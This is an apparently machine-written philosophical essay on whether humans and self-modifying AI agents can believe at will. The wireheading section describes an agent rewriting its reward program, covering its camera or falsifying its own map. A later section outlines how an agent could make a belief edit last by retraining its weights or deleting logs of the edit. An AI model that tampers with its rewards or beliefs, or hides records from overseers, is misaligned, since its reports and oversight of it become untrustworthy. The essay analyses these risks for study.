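# Believing at Will in Humans and in Self-Modifying Artificial Agents

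## Believing at will and the editing of artificial minds

Doxastic voluntarism is the thesis that people have voluntary control over at least some of their beliefs ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). To believe at will is to come to believe something directly, just by deciding to, and for a reason other than its truth. Most philosophers who write on the subject today doubt that anyone can do this, and doxastic involuntarism is the view that nobody can.

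According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), the American philosopher William Alston asked his readers in a well-known 1988 example whether they could start to believe, at that very moment, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a motive, he offered $500,000,000 and supposed that they cared much more about the money than about the truth. Alston thought he had no such power himself, and he very much doubted that any human being did. A reader could say the words or sign a declaration but would still not believe the claim.

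A computer program could keep its picture of the world in a file, with one line recording that the United States is independent. If the program has permission to write to the file, it can replace that line in a fraction of a second, whether or not the new line is true, and will then plan and answer questions based on the new line. Present-day AI systems are not built so simply, but many can alter some of what they will later take to be true. A self-modifying agent is one whose actions can change its own later beliefs, goals, memory, weights or code. A belief edit is a change to an agent's beliefs that someone, perhaps the agent itself, makes by altering the agent rather than by giving it evidence.

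### Belief, credence and acceptance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. People usually talk about belief as all or nothing, but they are more confident of some things than of others. Philosophers call degree of belief "credence" and express it as a probability from 0 to 1. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 with a credence of 1 and that it will rain tomorrow with a credence of 0.85. The literature on voluntarism deals mostly with outright belief, but credence is often the more convenient notion for machines, since many programs store or report probabilities.

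Accepting a claim means treating it as true when acting or planning, which does not require believing it. A defence lawyer who privately thinks the client guilty can accept the client's innocence for the length of the trial. People can accept things at will, because acceptance is an action or very like one. Alston used this to explain away many cases in which people seem to choose a belief. On his account, they have adopted a working hypothesis or resolved to act as if something were true. The reader with the half-billion-dollar offer could likewise accept that the United States is a colony, and plan a week around it, but would not earn the money, which was offered for believing it.

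The distinction between belief and acceptance can be hard to apply to machines. If someone instructs a language model to write as though the Moon landings were faked, it will usually do so, and this looks like acceptance. It is harder to classify a model that continues to treat a false claim as true after the instruction is removed.

### Direct and mediated control

Alston distinguished four kinds of control. A person has basic control over raising her arm, which she can do without doing anything else. She has non-basic immediate control over opening a door, which she can do right away, but only by doing something else, such as turning the handle, and only if nothing keeps the door shut. She has long-range control over lowering her weight, which takes repeated efforts over months, interspersed with other activities. She has indirect influence when her conduct affects an outcome she isn't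 aiming at, or one she aims at without much prospect of success. For example, her political opinions may drift if she spends more time with relatives who hold different views, even though she never set out to change them.

For most purposes these four reduce to two. Direct control is the power to bring something about at once, without doing anything else as a means to it. Only Alston's basic control qualifies. The other three are forms of mediated control, in which a person changes a belief by doing something that causes the change. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, illustrates the difference with blushing. A man can make himself blush by deliberately walking into an embarrassing situation, but this does not show that he can blush at will. Nearly everyone agrees that people have some mediated control over belief. Blaise Pascal advised people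 who wanted to believe to go to mass and spend time with the faithful. Others have mentioned hypnosis, or an imaginary pill that produces a chosen belief.

Some of these methods don't lead to false beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, a woman who wants to believe that the lights are on can flip the switch. She then sees that the lights are on, and her belief is correct. A belief pill would convince her that they were on even though the room was still dark. Flipping the switch changes her belief by giving her evidence, which neither the pill nor a belief edit does.

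Humans are poor at changing their beliefs at will. Alston argued that people who set out to acquire a particular belief over the long run very rarely succeed, and he concluded that they have influence over their beliefs but no reliable control. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a second handout from the same seminar, points out that this argument assumes control has to work most of the time when someone tries to use it.

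The program with the file meets that standard easily. It still has to issue a write command to change its belief, so its control is mediated, and it is no counterexample to doxastic involuntarism. But the command works at once, changes exactly the intended belief and hardly ever fails. The second handout distinguishes doing something that causes a result from doing something that constitutes it. If the program's belief is just the line in the file, then rewriting the line constitutes the change of belief rather than causing it. Very little then separates the program from a creature that believes at will. So the important difference between people and machines may lie in how good their mediated control is, even if direct control over belief is impossible for both.

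### What the human limit might protect

Two eighteenth-century philosophers considered what a mind with power over its own beliefs would be like. One of them, the Scot David Hume, asked how believing something differs from merely imagining it in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He reasoned that if the difference were an extra idea attached to the things we believe, the mind could attach that idea to any fiction, since it can combine its ideas as it likes. We could then "believe whatever" we please, which is contrary to daily experience. Anyone can picture a man's head on a horse's body, but nobody can choose to believe that such an animal ever lived. Hume concluded that belief consists in a feeling that the situation produces in us and that we cannot produce at will.

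The hypothesis Hume rejected fairly describes the program with the file. When a database marks each statement "true" or "false", the mark is the detachable extra ingredient that he thought human minds lacked. A program with permission to change the marks has the authority over them that he described.

Immanuel Kant said in his lectures on logic that if the will acted immediately on our convictions, we would constantly form "chimeras of a happy condition" and take them to be true. This goes further than Hume's claim about what such a mind could do, because it predicts what the mind would do. The prediction requires the extra premise that a creature able to choose between a pleasant belief and an accurate one would generally choose the pleasant one.

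Kant's remark suggests that the human inability to believe at will protects what philosophers call truth-tracking. Because people cannot simply replace their beliefs with their wishes, their beliefs can follow the facts. This idea is attractive, but it is easily read into arguments that do not contain it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, for example, argued in the 1970s that believing at will is impossible because beliefs aim at truth. The further claim that this impossibility keeps people's beliefs accurate needs its own support.

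The further claim calls for caution. Kant himself allowed that people affect their beliefs indirectly by choosing where to look for grounds, and a person who reads only one side of a question can arrive at a comfortable error without believing at will. Moreover, if Williams was right, his conclusion holds for every possible believer, including machines, yet the program that rewrites its file still ends up with a false entry. People must therefore be protected from that kind of error by a practical limit rather than by the concept of belief. They have no way to directly change one conviction in their own brains while leaving the rest alone.

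The inability to believe at will may also protect people from one another. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that governments use force in vain when they try to compel religious belief, because people cannot choose what they believe. Threats can produce only outward conformity. An agent able to edit its own beliefs could obey an order to believe, which would make it vulnerable to coercion as well as wishful thinking.

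### Where an artificial agent's beliefs can be changed

Most AI agents now consist of a language model and software that lets the model use tools, run code and keep notes. The language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. No single file lists such an agent's beliefs, and an intervention can alter them in four places.

| Place | What it is | Who can change it today | How long a change lasts |
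|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any text | The developer; anyone who has downloaded a model whose weights are public; customers, within limits, where a developer sells further training | Until someone trains or edits the model again |
| Stored memory | Notes, files and database entries that the software brings back in later sessions | Usually the agent itself, its user and the company operating it; sometimes outsiders who get text into what the agent saves | Until someone deletes or corrects the entry |
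| Context | The text in front of the model during the current task, including its own reasoning | Anyone who writes into it: the user, the operator, the author of a web page that the agent opens, the model | The current session |
| Internal activations | The intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes text | Whoever runs the model and can reach into the computation, such as its developer or a researcher working with public weights | As long as someone keeps intervening |

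An agent in ordinary use can write to its own context and often to its stored memory, but it normally cannot change its weights or activations. It could if it ran on public weights and had permission to start a training job, or if its developer gave it comparable access.

These places also differ in whether the model can question the edit. A note in a memory file or a sentence in the context affects the model only when the model reads it, and the model may doubt what it reads. An agent that leaves a false note for its later self knows that the note is false, but the later self receives it as testimony. A change to the weights or activations gives the model no statement to read and question, so it is the closest thing an artificial agent has to the belief pill.

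### What it means to credit a language model with beliefs

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs to edit. Researchers who say it does usually mean this in a modest sense. On one prominent view, interpretationism, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This view does not address whether the system has any inner experience.

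Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. They asked sixteen questions about each case. Three asked for a probability estimate in some form, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out of the game or take a bet at stated odds.

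If a model acts on a belief, one number for each case ought to account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder called this hidden number *z*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and assumed that it governs each yes-or-no decision *a* by a simple rule:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and α and β are constants that the researchers estimated separately for each question. Since β is positive, a stronger belief always makes the corresponding action more likely. The researchers then inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers for *z* instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.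 In the best models, the answer to a single plain question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The wording of the question also affected the weaker models. A bet that wins two points if an event occurs and loses one point otherwise is worth taking whenever the event's probability exceeds one third, so it poses the same problem as an instruction to act above a probability of one third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher level of confidence when the question took the form of a bet. The strongest model showed almost no such effect.

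This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict what they do, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence through the same mechanisms as people. Their method also has trouble separating belief from acceptance, because a model that merely treated a claim as true throughout all sixteen questions would produce the same pattern as one that believed it.

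It is also unclear whose belief the number measures. Copies of a model with identical weights share most of what they learned in training, but each copy reads different text and reasons differently. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which passage the model had written. A model can thus change its credence by writing out its reasoning, without new evidence or an edit to its weights.

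Another doubt is how firmly models hold what they appear to believe. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla 2026) uses "belief" in a deliberately thin sense, in which a model believes a claim if it endorses the claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. The researchers took five claims that hardly any adult would give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and tried to argue sixteen models out of them without offering any relevant evidence. In some conversations, the researcher got the model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, then asked it to accept on trust that Barcelona is the Spanish capital, and some models did. Across the tested models and claims, the team found conversations in which models reversed a claim or suspended judgment on it, though some of the newer models held out longer. Because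 the researchers were looking for conversations that would have this effect, the study does not show how often ordinary users would happen to have one. But persistent conversation was enough to make some of these models stop affirming that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas a person could not come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 for any sum of money.

### Tampering with rewards, observations and beliefs

The ability to edit a belief does not give an agent a reason to do so. The motive that AI researchers have studied most comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. The designer intends the reward to track success at some task. An agent is wireheading if it raises the reward by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. The name refers to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through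 an electrode, and neglected to eat and sleep.

This can take several forms. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera, a stored map of which rooms are dirty, and a small program that computes its reward from how clean the floors appear.

The robot might tamper with the reward by rewriting the scoring program, or the memory that holds the score, so that the score is always at its maximum. The camera would still show crumbs, and the map would still mark the kitchen as dirty.

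The robot might instead tamper with its observations by sticking a photograph of a spotless floor over its camera lens. The scoring program would then work as its designer intended, but on false input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these two cases separately because they call for different remedies. One remedy for the photograph, which they take from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from what the robot believes about the floor rather than from what its camera shows. A robot that remembers covering its own lens has no reason to change its belief about the floor, so the photograph doesn't increase its reward.

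With that remedy in place, the robot could still tamper with its map, editing it so that every room counts as clean. This is belief-level wireheading, in which the agent makes itself believe that things are going well. The other two kinds of tampering leave the robot with an accurate record of the crumbs in the kitchen, but this one erases that record, so the robot has no grounds for going back to work unless something prompts it to look again.

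Usage of "wireheading" varies. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the term for direct interference with the reward signal and uses other names for tampering with the scoring program or its inputs. All of these differ from exploiting a badly written reward. If the robot earned points for each gram of dirt collected, it could empty its bag onto the carpet and collect the same dirt again, while its camera, map and scoring program all worked correctly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains that a better description of the task fixes a badly written reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

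People already have ways of doing the first two things to themselves. Drugs act on the brain's reward system more or less directly, and Everitt and colleagues count virtual-reality headsets as a way of feeding it false input, though the wearer knows that the beach is not there. People have no dependable tool for the third kind, Kant's chimeras, and this is where the human limit on belief would protect them, if it does so at all.

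This leaves three questions about artificial agents. The first is whether machines really lack the limit, or whether something about belief or the way these systems are built restores it. The second is whether a machine would use the freedom. A robot whose goal is a high score gains from falsifying its map, while one whose goal is clean floors seems only to lose by it. The third is whether an agent that starts out with a commitment to evidence would choose to keep it. Such an agent is disposed to let evidence set its beliefs even when another belief would be more useful or pleasant, but it might be able to edit that disposition as well.

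## Philosophical arguments that belief cannot be chosen

Philosophers who deny that anyone can believe at will disagree about why. Some defend a psychological version of the view, on which human minds happen to lack the power. Others defend a conceptual version, on which nothing could be both a belief and something a person does at will, so the power is impossible in the same way as a square circle.

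The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English Dominican, with an argument for each version. Holcot thought that anyone who honestly consulted his own experience would find that he could not settle an open question by an act of will. He also thought that the idea of believing at will contradicted itself, since a man who believed whatever he liked would have to believe claims that did not appear true to him.

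If the obstacle is a feature of human psychology, an engineer could build a mind without it, but if it lies in the concept of belief, no engineer could remove it, because whatever the machine did at will would not be believing. Alston's half-billion-dollar offer supports only the psychological version, since it relies on readers trying to believe and noticing that they fail. The conceptual version needs an argument, and the one later writers discuss most is about a page long.

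### Williams on truth and the will

That page comes from "Deciding to Believe", which Bernard Williams published in 1970 and reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (1973). He was interested in plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining or that the substance on the table is salt. Before turning to the will, he listed five features of belief.

Most importantly, Williams held that beliefs aim at truth, by which he meant three things. First, we can assess a belief as true or false, which we cannot do with a habit. Second, to believe something is to believe that it is true, so someone who recognises that one of their beliefs is false thereby gives it up. Third, someone who says "I believe that it is raining" is normally telling the hearer that it is raining. This is why "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining" sounds paradoxical, while "Jones believes that it is raining,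 but it is not raining" does not.

The other four features are simpler. The basic way to express a belief is to assert it. People can believe something without asserting it, or assert it without believing it. They can base beliefs on evidence. Their beliefs, together with their aims, explain what they do.

*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* describes a machine that Williams then imagined. Its internal states are true or false, it expresses them in assertions, and it bases them on evidence. But it has no will, so it cannot choose to assert anything other than what its states represent, and it can never be insincere. Williams thought we would credit it with a rudimentary kind of knowledge but not even a rudimentary kind of belief. For him, the ability to be insincere is part of what separates a believer from a device that registers facts.

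Williams's machine is reliably fitted to the truth partly because it has no will that could interfere. A language model that writes on request as though the Moon landings were faked already differs from this machine, whether or not its compliance counts as a choice. An agent that can edit its own memory differs even more, because its actions can change its states as well as its assertions.

### Before the act and after it

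Williams contrasted believing with blushing. Nobody may be able to blush in the way that people hold their breath, but if so, that is just how people happen to be. He thought the inability to believe at will went deeper, and his main reason was that beliefs aim at truth. It yields one argument about the moment before a person believes at will and another about the time afterwards. Following the reconstruction in *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1*, the argument from before the act runs roughly like this:

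1. If a woman can believe at will, there is some claim that she can will herself to believe whether or not it is true.
2. Anything she can choose to do, she can choose in full consciousness of what she is doing.
3. Nobody can choose in full consciousness to believe something whether or not it is true, because a belief purports to represent reality.
4. So she cannot believe at will.

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think people can choose a belief only when the evidence leaves the matter open. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Carl Ginet's example of a driver who, fifty miles into a trip, decides to believe that she locked her front door. She has some evidence that she did, and she isn't prepared to believe it regardless of the evidence. The second premise is also doubtful, since a baseball player may hit a pitch voluntarily without being fully conscious of what he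 is doing.

The most serious problem is that "whether or not it is true" is ambiguous. Perhaps nobody could aim at having a belief that she would hold regardless of the truth, but a person might aim at having an ordinary belief without caring whether it is true. Jonathan Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), pointed out that someone could plan to acquire a false belief, foresee that she would be deluded, and want to be. She would still think of the state she wanted as a belief, because anything less would not give her the confidence she was after.

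Williams seems to have had doubts about this argument himself, because he went on to a more cautious one about what happens after the act:

1. If a woman can believe at will, she must be able to know that she can.
2. To know this, she must be able to recognise some belief she now holds as one that she acquired at will.
3. To acquire a belief at will is to acquire it whether or not it is true.
4. Nobody can, in full consciousness, take a claim to be true and also know that she came to hold it whether or not it was true.
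5. So she cannot believe at will.

Barbara Winters published the best-known reply in 1979. *Deciding to Believe Redux* (Buckareff 2014) explains that she distinguished the way a person acquires a belief from what sustains it. Suppose a traveller wills herself to believe that her train leaves from platform 4, and then sees platform 4 on the departure board. She can know that her belief began as an act of will, because what she saw on the board now sustains it. Winters also thought the traveller could learn of her power without noticing herself use it, either from reliable witnesses or by inferring it from other facts about herself. She might even have the power without knowing it. Buckareff has some doubts about that last suggestion, since using an ability intentionally seems to require some awareness of having it, but he agrees that Williams's argument fails.

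Winters proposed a weaker thesis instead. She held that nobody can believe both that they have a certain belief and that this belief arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth. This leaves room for believing at will, because it restricts only what a person can think about their own belief while they have it. They can satisfy the restriction by forgetting where the belief came from or by finding evidence for it later.

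### The Credamites

Bennett shared Williams's conviction that believing at will is conceptually impossible, but he imagined a community, Credam, whose members seem to do it. They can come to believe something because they see an advantage in believing it. They seldom do, because they seldom think "I don't believe this, but it would be good if I did." Occasionally one gives in to the temptation, sometimes just to amuse the others. A Credamite with no talent for acting can still behave exactly as though he believed something, by coming to believe it.

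A Credamite uses this power only on a claim that he has already considered and seen some evidence for, but for which he thought the opposing evidence stronger. He wills himself to find the claim more probable, succeeds, and forgets that he did so. The community once paid volunteers to acquire beliefs that conflicted deeply with everything else they thought. Every attempt failed, because forgetting would have required the volunteers to change their other beliefs too drastically.

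A Credamite who is later told that he willed a belief may dismiss the report. If he accepts it, he usually loses the belief and remembers willing it. He keeps the belief only if he has come across evidence for it in the meantime. So every Credamite knows that he sometimes believes at will, although he never holds a belief that he remembers having willed. Williams thought this combination impossible. Bennett concluded only that Williams had given no reason why Credam couldn't exist, not that it could.

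Williams also argued from perception. A person can believe something because it is so, as when a man believes that it is raining because it is raining and his eyes work, and Williams thought this was central to our idea of factual belief. He argued that a state people could produce at will would have no regular connection with their surroundings and so could not be a belief. Bennett agreed that beliefs must usually come from the senses but saw no reason why they always must. A state that does not come from the senses can still be a belief because of how it combines with the person's desires and other beliefs to guide action. A robot vacuum cleaner that filled in its entire map at will would arguably have no beliefs about the floor, but if it falsified only the entry for the kitchen, it would still have many, including a false one about the kitchen.

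Bennett also objected that both of Williams's reasons would rule out acquiring beliefs through hypnosis, brainwashing or drugs, since these also produce beliefs regardless of whether they are true. Yet Williams accepted that people can acquire beliefs in these ways. An argument against believing at will has to explain why people cannot acquire beliefs directly at will when they can do so by indirect means, and neither of Williams's arguments relies on that difference.

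### What protects people in practice

Bennett used an imagined case to show how little might separate direct from indirect control. A woman badly wants to spend the evening confident that the weather will be fine tomorrow, so she thinks of fine weather, snaps her fingers in a certain way, and is convinced. She formed the belief by means of the snap, so she did not believe at will. Bennett noted that people have no technique this fast and reliable, but that the concept of belief does not exclude one.

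Bennett then tried to explain why a person who wants a belief needs some means of acquiring it. He took a belief to be a disposition, roughly a readiness to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Dispositions depend on an underlying state, so nobody can acquire a belief without some other change, presumably in the brain, just as nobody can make a lump soluble without changing its composition or structure. He therefore proposed that a person who wants a belief must always aim at something else that will bring that change about.

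Five of Bennett's friends independently found the flaw in his explanation. Raising an arm always involves some exact path and speed. People don't aim at those details, but they still raise their arms at will. So a person can do something at will without having in mind every change it requires. Bennett gave up the explanation and presented his paper as the record of a failure.

Bennett's failed explanation includes a case that is relevant to machines. He allowed that an expert in biofeedback, the technique of controlling one's bodily processes by watching measurements of them, might be able to fix attention directly on the neural basis of a belief. He wrote that none of us can do this and probably none of us ever will. Together with the finger-snap, this case suggests that people cannot believe at will in practice because they lack a fast, reliable way to do it. Attending Mass, hypnosis and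 selective reading are neither fast nor reliable.

An agent with write access to its own weights is in a better position, even if it doesn't know which of its billions of weights carry a given belief. Bennett himself observed that someone can make two documents identical without knowing how they differ, by running a program that compares them and edits one to match the other. Similarly, an agent could start a training job on text that asserts the claim and let training adjust the relevant weights.

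### Belief as the answer to a question

Pamela Hieronymi offered a different explanation of why nobody can believe at will. In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), she argued that to believe that the butler did it is to have answered the question of whether he did. Others can therefore ask someone who believes this why she does, and criticise her if her reasons are bad.

This allows two kinds of reason in favour of a belief. Some bear on whether the claim is true, such as the butler's grudge and his fondness for poisons. Others bear only on whether the belief would be good to have. Suppose that a woman's life depends on her testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to want to believe him innocent. But if she finds this reason convincing, she comes to believe that it would be good to believe him innocent, and she may intend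 to do something about it. She still hasn't answered whether he is innocent, because the danger to her life does not bear on that question. The same goes for Alston's money.

Hieronymi argues that to believe at will, a person would have to settle a question for reasons that she herself does not think settle it. Hieronymi thinks this is impossible because of what beliefs are, not because people lack some ability. Her conclusion therefore does not depend on forgetting, or on anything else that happens after the act.

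People control their beliefs in two other ways. They exercise what Hieronymi calls evaluative control whenever they think about what is true and change their minds. They exercise managerial control when they act on themselves to produce a belief, much as they might act on a car or a coffee cup. For example, someone kept awake by worry about friends driving home through a storm can phone them, and someone with access to a belief pill could take it. In Hieronymi's view, the Credamites have an unusually convenient kind of managerial control because they can make themselves believe without taking any steps, but making oneself believe is still different from believing.

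*Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) compares the Credamite to a god who could make soup just by deciding that there should be soup. The god would make soup more easily than a cook does, but no more voluntarily, and the soup would still be a product of the action. Likewise, the Credamite's belief is a product of the decision rather than the action itself.

Kant worried that a will with power over conviction would fill the mind with pleasant errors. The conceptual obstacle that Hieronymi describes has little to do with keeping beliefs accurate, since it applies equally to intentions. A person may see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, but see no reason to retaliate once the attack has come. She cannot form the intention for the sake of deterrence alone, though she might rig her bombs to explode at home if she fails to launch them. Resentment and trust work the same way. The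 obstacle applies to any attitude that embodies a person's answer to some question other than whether the attitude is worth having.

### Setiya's objection and the charge of triviality

Kieran Setiya objected in 2008 that Hieronymi's argument proves too much. Believing is a state, like being tall, rather than an action, so the proper question is whether people can *form* beliefs at will. But if her argument worked for forming beliefs, it would show that nobody can even intend to form one, and people clearly can. For example, someone might intend to form a belief on some matter next month without having considered how.

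Hieronymi replies, in part, that the distinction misdescribes belief. A person's beliefs are her present view of things, not a record of what she once thought, the way last week's lecture on her hard drive is. When she reconsiders the evidence, her beliefs change as she thinks, without any further act of revision. Hieronymi also accepts that if forming a belief means answering the question of whether something is so, nobody can intend to do it as an ordinary action, though people can intend to investigate, to deliberate, or to bring it about that they end up with an answer.

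The hard-drive comparison is awkward for artificial agents, because many of them keep notes in the way that Hieronymi says people do not keep beliefs. Such a note might become a belief only when the agent reads it and starts to rely on it. That seems right for a memory file but fits a model's weights less well, since the model never reads them as notes.

Setiya's argument against believing at will assumes that nobody can hold a belief while thinking it unjustified, and that people who do something intentionally know they are doing it. Someone who formed a belief at will would therefore know that it was unjustified, and so could not hold it. Hieronymi doubts both assumptions. A woman having an affair may be convinced that her lover will leave his wife, while fully aware that she has no grounds for thinking so. A manager may flirt with his staff on purpose without admitting to himself that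 he is doing it.

Vermaire's *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* (2022) argues that every available version of the view that belief cannot be chosen is either false or trivial. If forming a belief just means acquiring one, people can do it intentionally by flipping a light switch, which changes what they believe about the light. A defender might reply that the person must be won over by the evidence she already has. Vermaire answers with an imaginary pill that alters a person's standards of evidence, so that an argument that never moved her seems unanswerable. If the defender insists that the standards must also stay fixed, the claim may be true, but it no longer matters much. Vermaire pictures trapped miners whom an eccentric will rescue only if they believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. The others would have little sympathy for a miner who complained that he could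 not acquire this belief *without changing his standards*.

Vermaire objects to Hieronymi by comparing believing with promising. A man who intends to promise his help with a house move is not bound to help until he makes the promise. This delay does not prevent him from promising intentionally, so Vermaire argues that a similar delay between intending and believing need not prevent anyone from believing intentionally. The comparison shows that the delay alone is not enough to support Hieronymi's conclusion. However, it does not address Hieronymi's central point that people can promise for the sake of a reward but cannot answer a factual question on the basis of one.

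Vermaire's complaint still holds. Hieronymi's conclusion is plausible because it is so modest. She grants that people might one day make themselves believe things against the evidence, and calls the limits on doing so merely "technological". She also concedes that someone who only wants to engineer beliefs might be interested only in the limits on the Credamites.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

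Rik Peels and Andrew Reisner found a small class of cases in which believing something for a practical reason does not conflict with believing what is true. In Peels's *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015), as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, a mind-reading scientist promises you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. You will be right whether you believe or disbelieve this, so you can believe it for the sake of the money without giving up any accuracy.

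In Reisner's example, a display predicts what number a subject, Alice, expects to see. If she expects a number *n* of zero or more, it shows *n*/2 + 1, and if she expects a negative number, it shows *n*/2 − 1. If she expects 10, it will show 6, and she will lose her belief once she works this out. But if she expects 2 it will show 2, and if she expects −2 it will show −2, so she can settle on either and be right. From this, Reisner claims only a very limited power to believe at will. Since these beliefs come out true, they are not a model for an agent that wants to believe that dirty floors are clean.

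### Is editing as direct as raising an arm?

Someone might object that although people need a pill or a hypnotist to give themselves a chosen belief, an agent with access to its own states could have a built-in operation that installs one. The agent would not have to think about files or weights, just as a person does not have to think about neurons to raise an arm. On this view, editing a belief is as direct as any bodily movement, so the agent believes at will.

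The objection is right about directness. Bennett distinguishes the events that must occur between a decision and its result from the means a person consciously adopts. Nerve signals come between deciding to raise an arm and the arm going up, but nobody sends them as a means of raising it. An agent's designers could hide its weight changes from its deliberation just as thoroughly. If believing at will only means acquiring a belief by direct control, as a basic action, neither biology nor Bennett's analysis shows that a machine couldn't do it.

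Hieronymi's argument withstands the objection, as a failed edit shows. Suppose the agent decides to believe that its project will succeed, but the system refuses permission for the change. We can ask the agent why it wanted the belief, but it makes no sense to ask why it thinks the project will succeed, because it does not yet think so. The case is different when a man decides to raise his arm and sudden paralysis stops him. His decision already commits him to raising it, and he can explain why he was going to. The agent has only decided to produce a belief, however quickly it can do so.

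Dion Scott-Kakures had a different reason for denying that believing at will could be a basic act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued in 1994 that a person who believes at will has to move from an outlook that does not support the belief to one that includes it. Basic actions require guidance, and she cannot guide or monitor this move from either outlook. A separate process could monitor an artificial agent's edit to its own beliefs and check that it had worked, but then the agent would be relying on a tool, and its control would again be mediated.

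Some of Bennett's friends suggested that a creature could be wired so that wanting to believe something immediately caused the belief, without any decision. Bennett agreed that this was conceivable but denied that the resulting belief would be voluntary. A man can intelligibly wish that his arm would rise simply because he wants it to, without his raising it, so doing something voluntarily must involve more than wanting it and having it happen. A machine wired this way would be a thorough wishful thinker, but it would not believe at will. Its designers might have built it that way by accident.

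In each of these designs, the agent can end up with the false belief it wanted, even though the conceptual barrier remains. The barrier determines how to describe what the agent did, but whether the agent can do it depends on its access, its tools and what happens to the belief afterwards.

### What a lasting belief edit requires

To tell his story of the Credamites, Bennett had to work out what would keep a chosen belief in place. The story suggests four conditions for an edit to a belief to last.

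The new state has to work as a belief. On Bennett's account, the agent must be ready to act in ways that would serve its goals if the claim were true. A line in a memory file does not qualify if the agent reads it, doubts it and plans without relying on it. A sentence that a model will repeat but never use in its reasoning does not qualify either.

The agent must also have forgotten where the belief came from, or its origin must no longer matter. Buckareff holds that people who notice one of their beliefs must be able to point to some evidence for it, or they will find it impossible or at least very difficult to keep believing it. Hieronymi's example of the woman and her lover suggests that "very difficult" is the safer claim, and a machine might not find it difficult at all. The Credamites forget automatically, but software tends to leave traces such as command logs, file dates and backups.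 An agent that found a record of its own edit would be like a Credamite whose neighbour has told him what he did. It could delete the record in advance or arrange to encounter some evidence for the belief later, as Winters's distinction allows.

A chosen belief also has to fit the agent's other beliefs. The paid volunteers in Credam failed because their chosen beliefs did not fit. Alston's example, the belief that the United States is still a British colony, would be hard to install for the same reason. Anyone who held it would have to make sense of the country's presidents, its embassies and the Fourth of July. An isolated belief, such as one about tomorrow's weather, would require far fewer changes to other beliefs. Researchers have studied how far this holds for language models by implanting false facts in them.

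Finally, later evidence must not undo the edit. A belief about tomorrow's weather lasts only until tomorrow. A robot that has marked the kitchen as clean will see the crumbs again when it next enters, unless its new belief gives it no reason to go there. To prevent this, an agent could choose to believe claims that it will rarely check, or it could change how it weighs evidence, as Vermaire's pill does.

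This requirement is in tension with the need for the new state to work as a belief. Beliefs ordinarily change when the evidence does, so the more firmly an agent shields a state from evidence, the less reason there is to call it a belief. The Credamites keep their chosen beliefs open to refutation and sometimes lose them. An agent that wanted its edit to be permanent might have to settle for something closer to a fixed assumption, which would guide its behaviour just as effectively.

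## Experiments on how far wishes move human beliefs

Alston's case against believing at will relied on what he and his readers noticed when they tried it. Researchers have since looked for firmer evidence. Some asked members of the public whether people can choose what they believe. Others gave participants a motive to hold a particular belief, paid them to be accurate, and measured how far the motive shifted their beliefs.

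### What people say about choosing beliefs

In *Choosing and Refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) showed online participants short stories about people who decide to believe something. In one, a governor tells his staff that anyone who stays in his administration must believe that a certain bill will pass. His chief of staff wants to stay, so she chooses to believe it. In other versions, the governor demands a different mental state, such as knowing or wanting. The 350 participants each read one of ten versions and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

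Participants' average agreement that Mrs Platters could choose the required state was 5.58 when that state was belief, higher than for any of the other nine states. They were much less sure that the choice had worked. Their average agreement that she now believed the bill would pass because she had chosen to was not reliably above the neutral point of 4.

In a later experiment, 213 participants read about a man called Malcolm who was planning a party and either chose or refused to believe that it would rain. The forecast made little difference to their answers. They mostly agreed that Malcolm believed it would rain if he had chosen to, even when the chance of rain was 5% (an average of 5.63), and mostly disagreed if he had refused, even when the chance was 95% (2.54). In a further experiment, with 128 other participants, Malcolm either read that it was probably raining or saw what looked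 like drops hitting his window sill. Participants were undecided, on average, only when he had seen the drops and still refused to believe that it was raining.

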